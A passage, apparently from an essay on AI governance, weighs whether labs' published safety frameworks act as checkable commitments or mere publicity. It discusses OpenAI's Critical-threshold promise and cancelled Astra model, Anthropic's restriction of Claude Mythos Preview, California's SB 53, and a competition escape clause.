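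The opposing view is that publishing creates commitments outsiders can check. GPT-6 Astra is the best example. OpenAI had said publicly what it would do if a model reached the Critical threshold, so reporters could compare its promise with its actions, and the UK AI Security Institute could test whether the rating was right. OpenAI's admission about monitoring in the system card also gave critics evidence they couldn't easily have gathered themselves.

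The decisions on Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra don't clearly support either view. Both companies gave up something valuable, so publicity alone is a poor explanation. But Anthropic's framework hadn't required it to restrict Mythos Preview, and OpenAI said it cancelled Astra because of the model's test results. Responsible managers with good tests could have made both decisions without publishing anything.

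A document can also start as publicity and become a constraint later. Promising in 2023 to slow down for a Critical model required almost no change from OpenAI, because no model was close. By August 2026, breaking the promise would have been embarrassing and possibly illegal under SB 53. A promise can become a constraint in this way only if it is specific and survives later revisions, so removing a number from a threshold matters more than it might seem.

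Competition could put more pressure on these commitments. The Decoder reports that OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk doesn't increase. OpenAI itself would judge whether risk had increased, probably while losing customers. For this reason, Jackson argues that governments should assess frontier models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.
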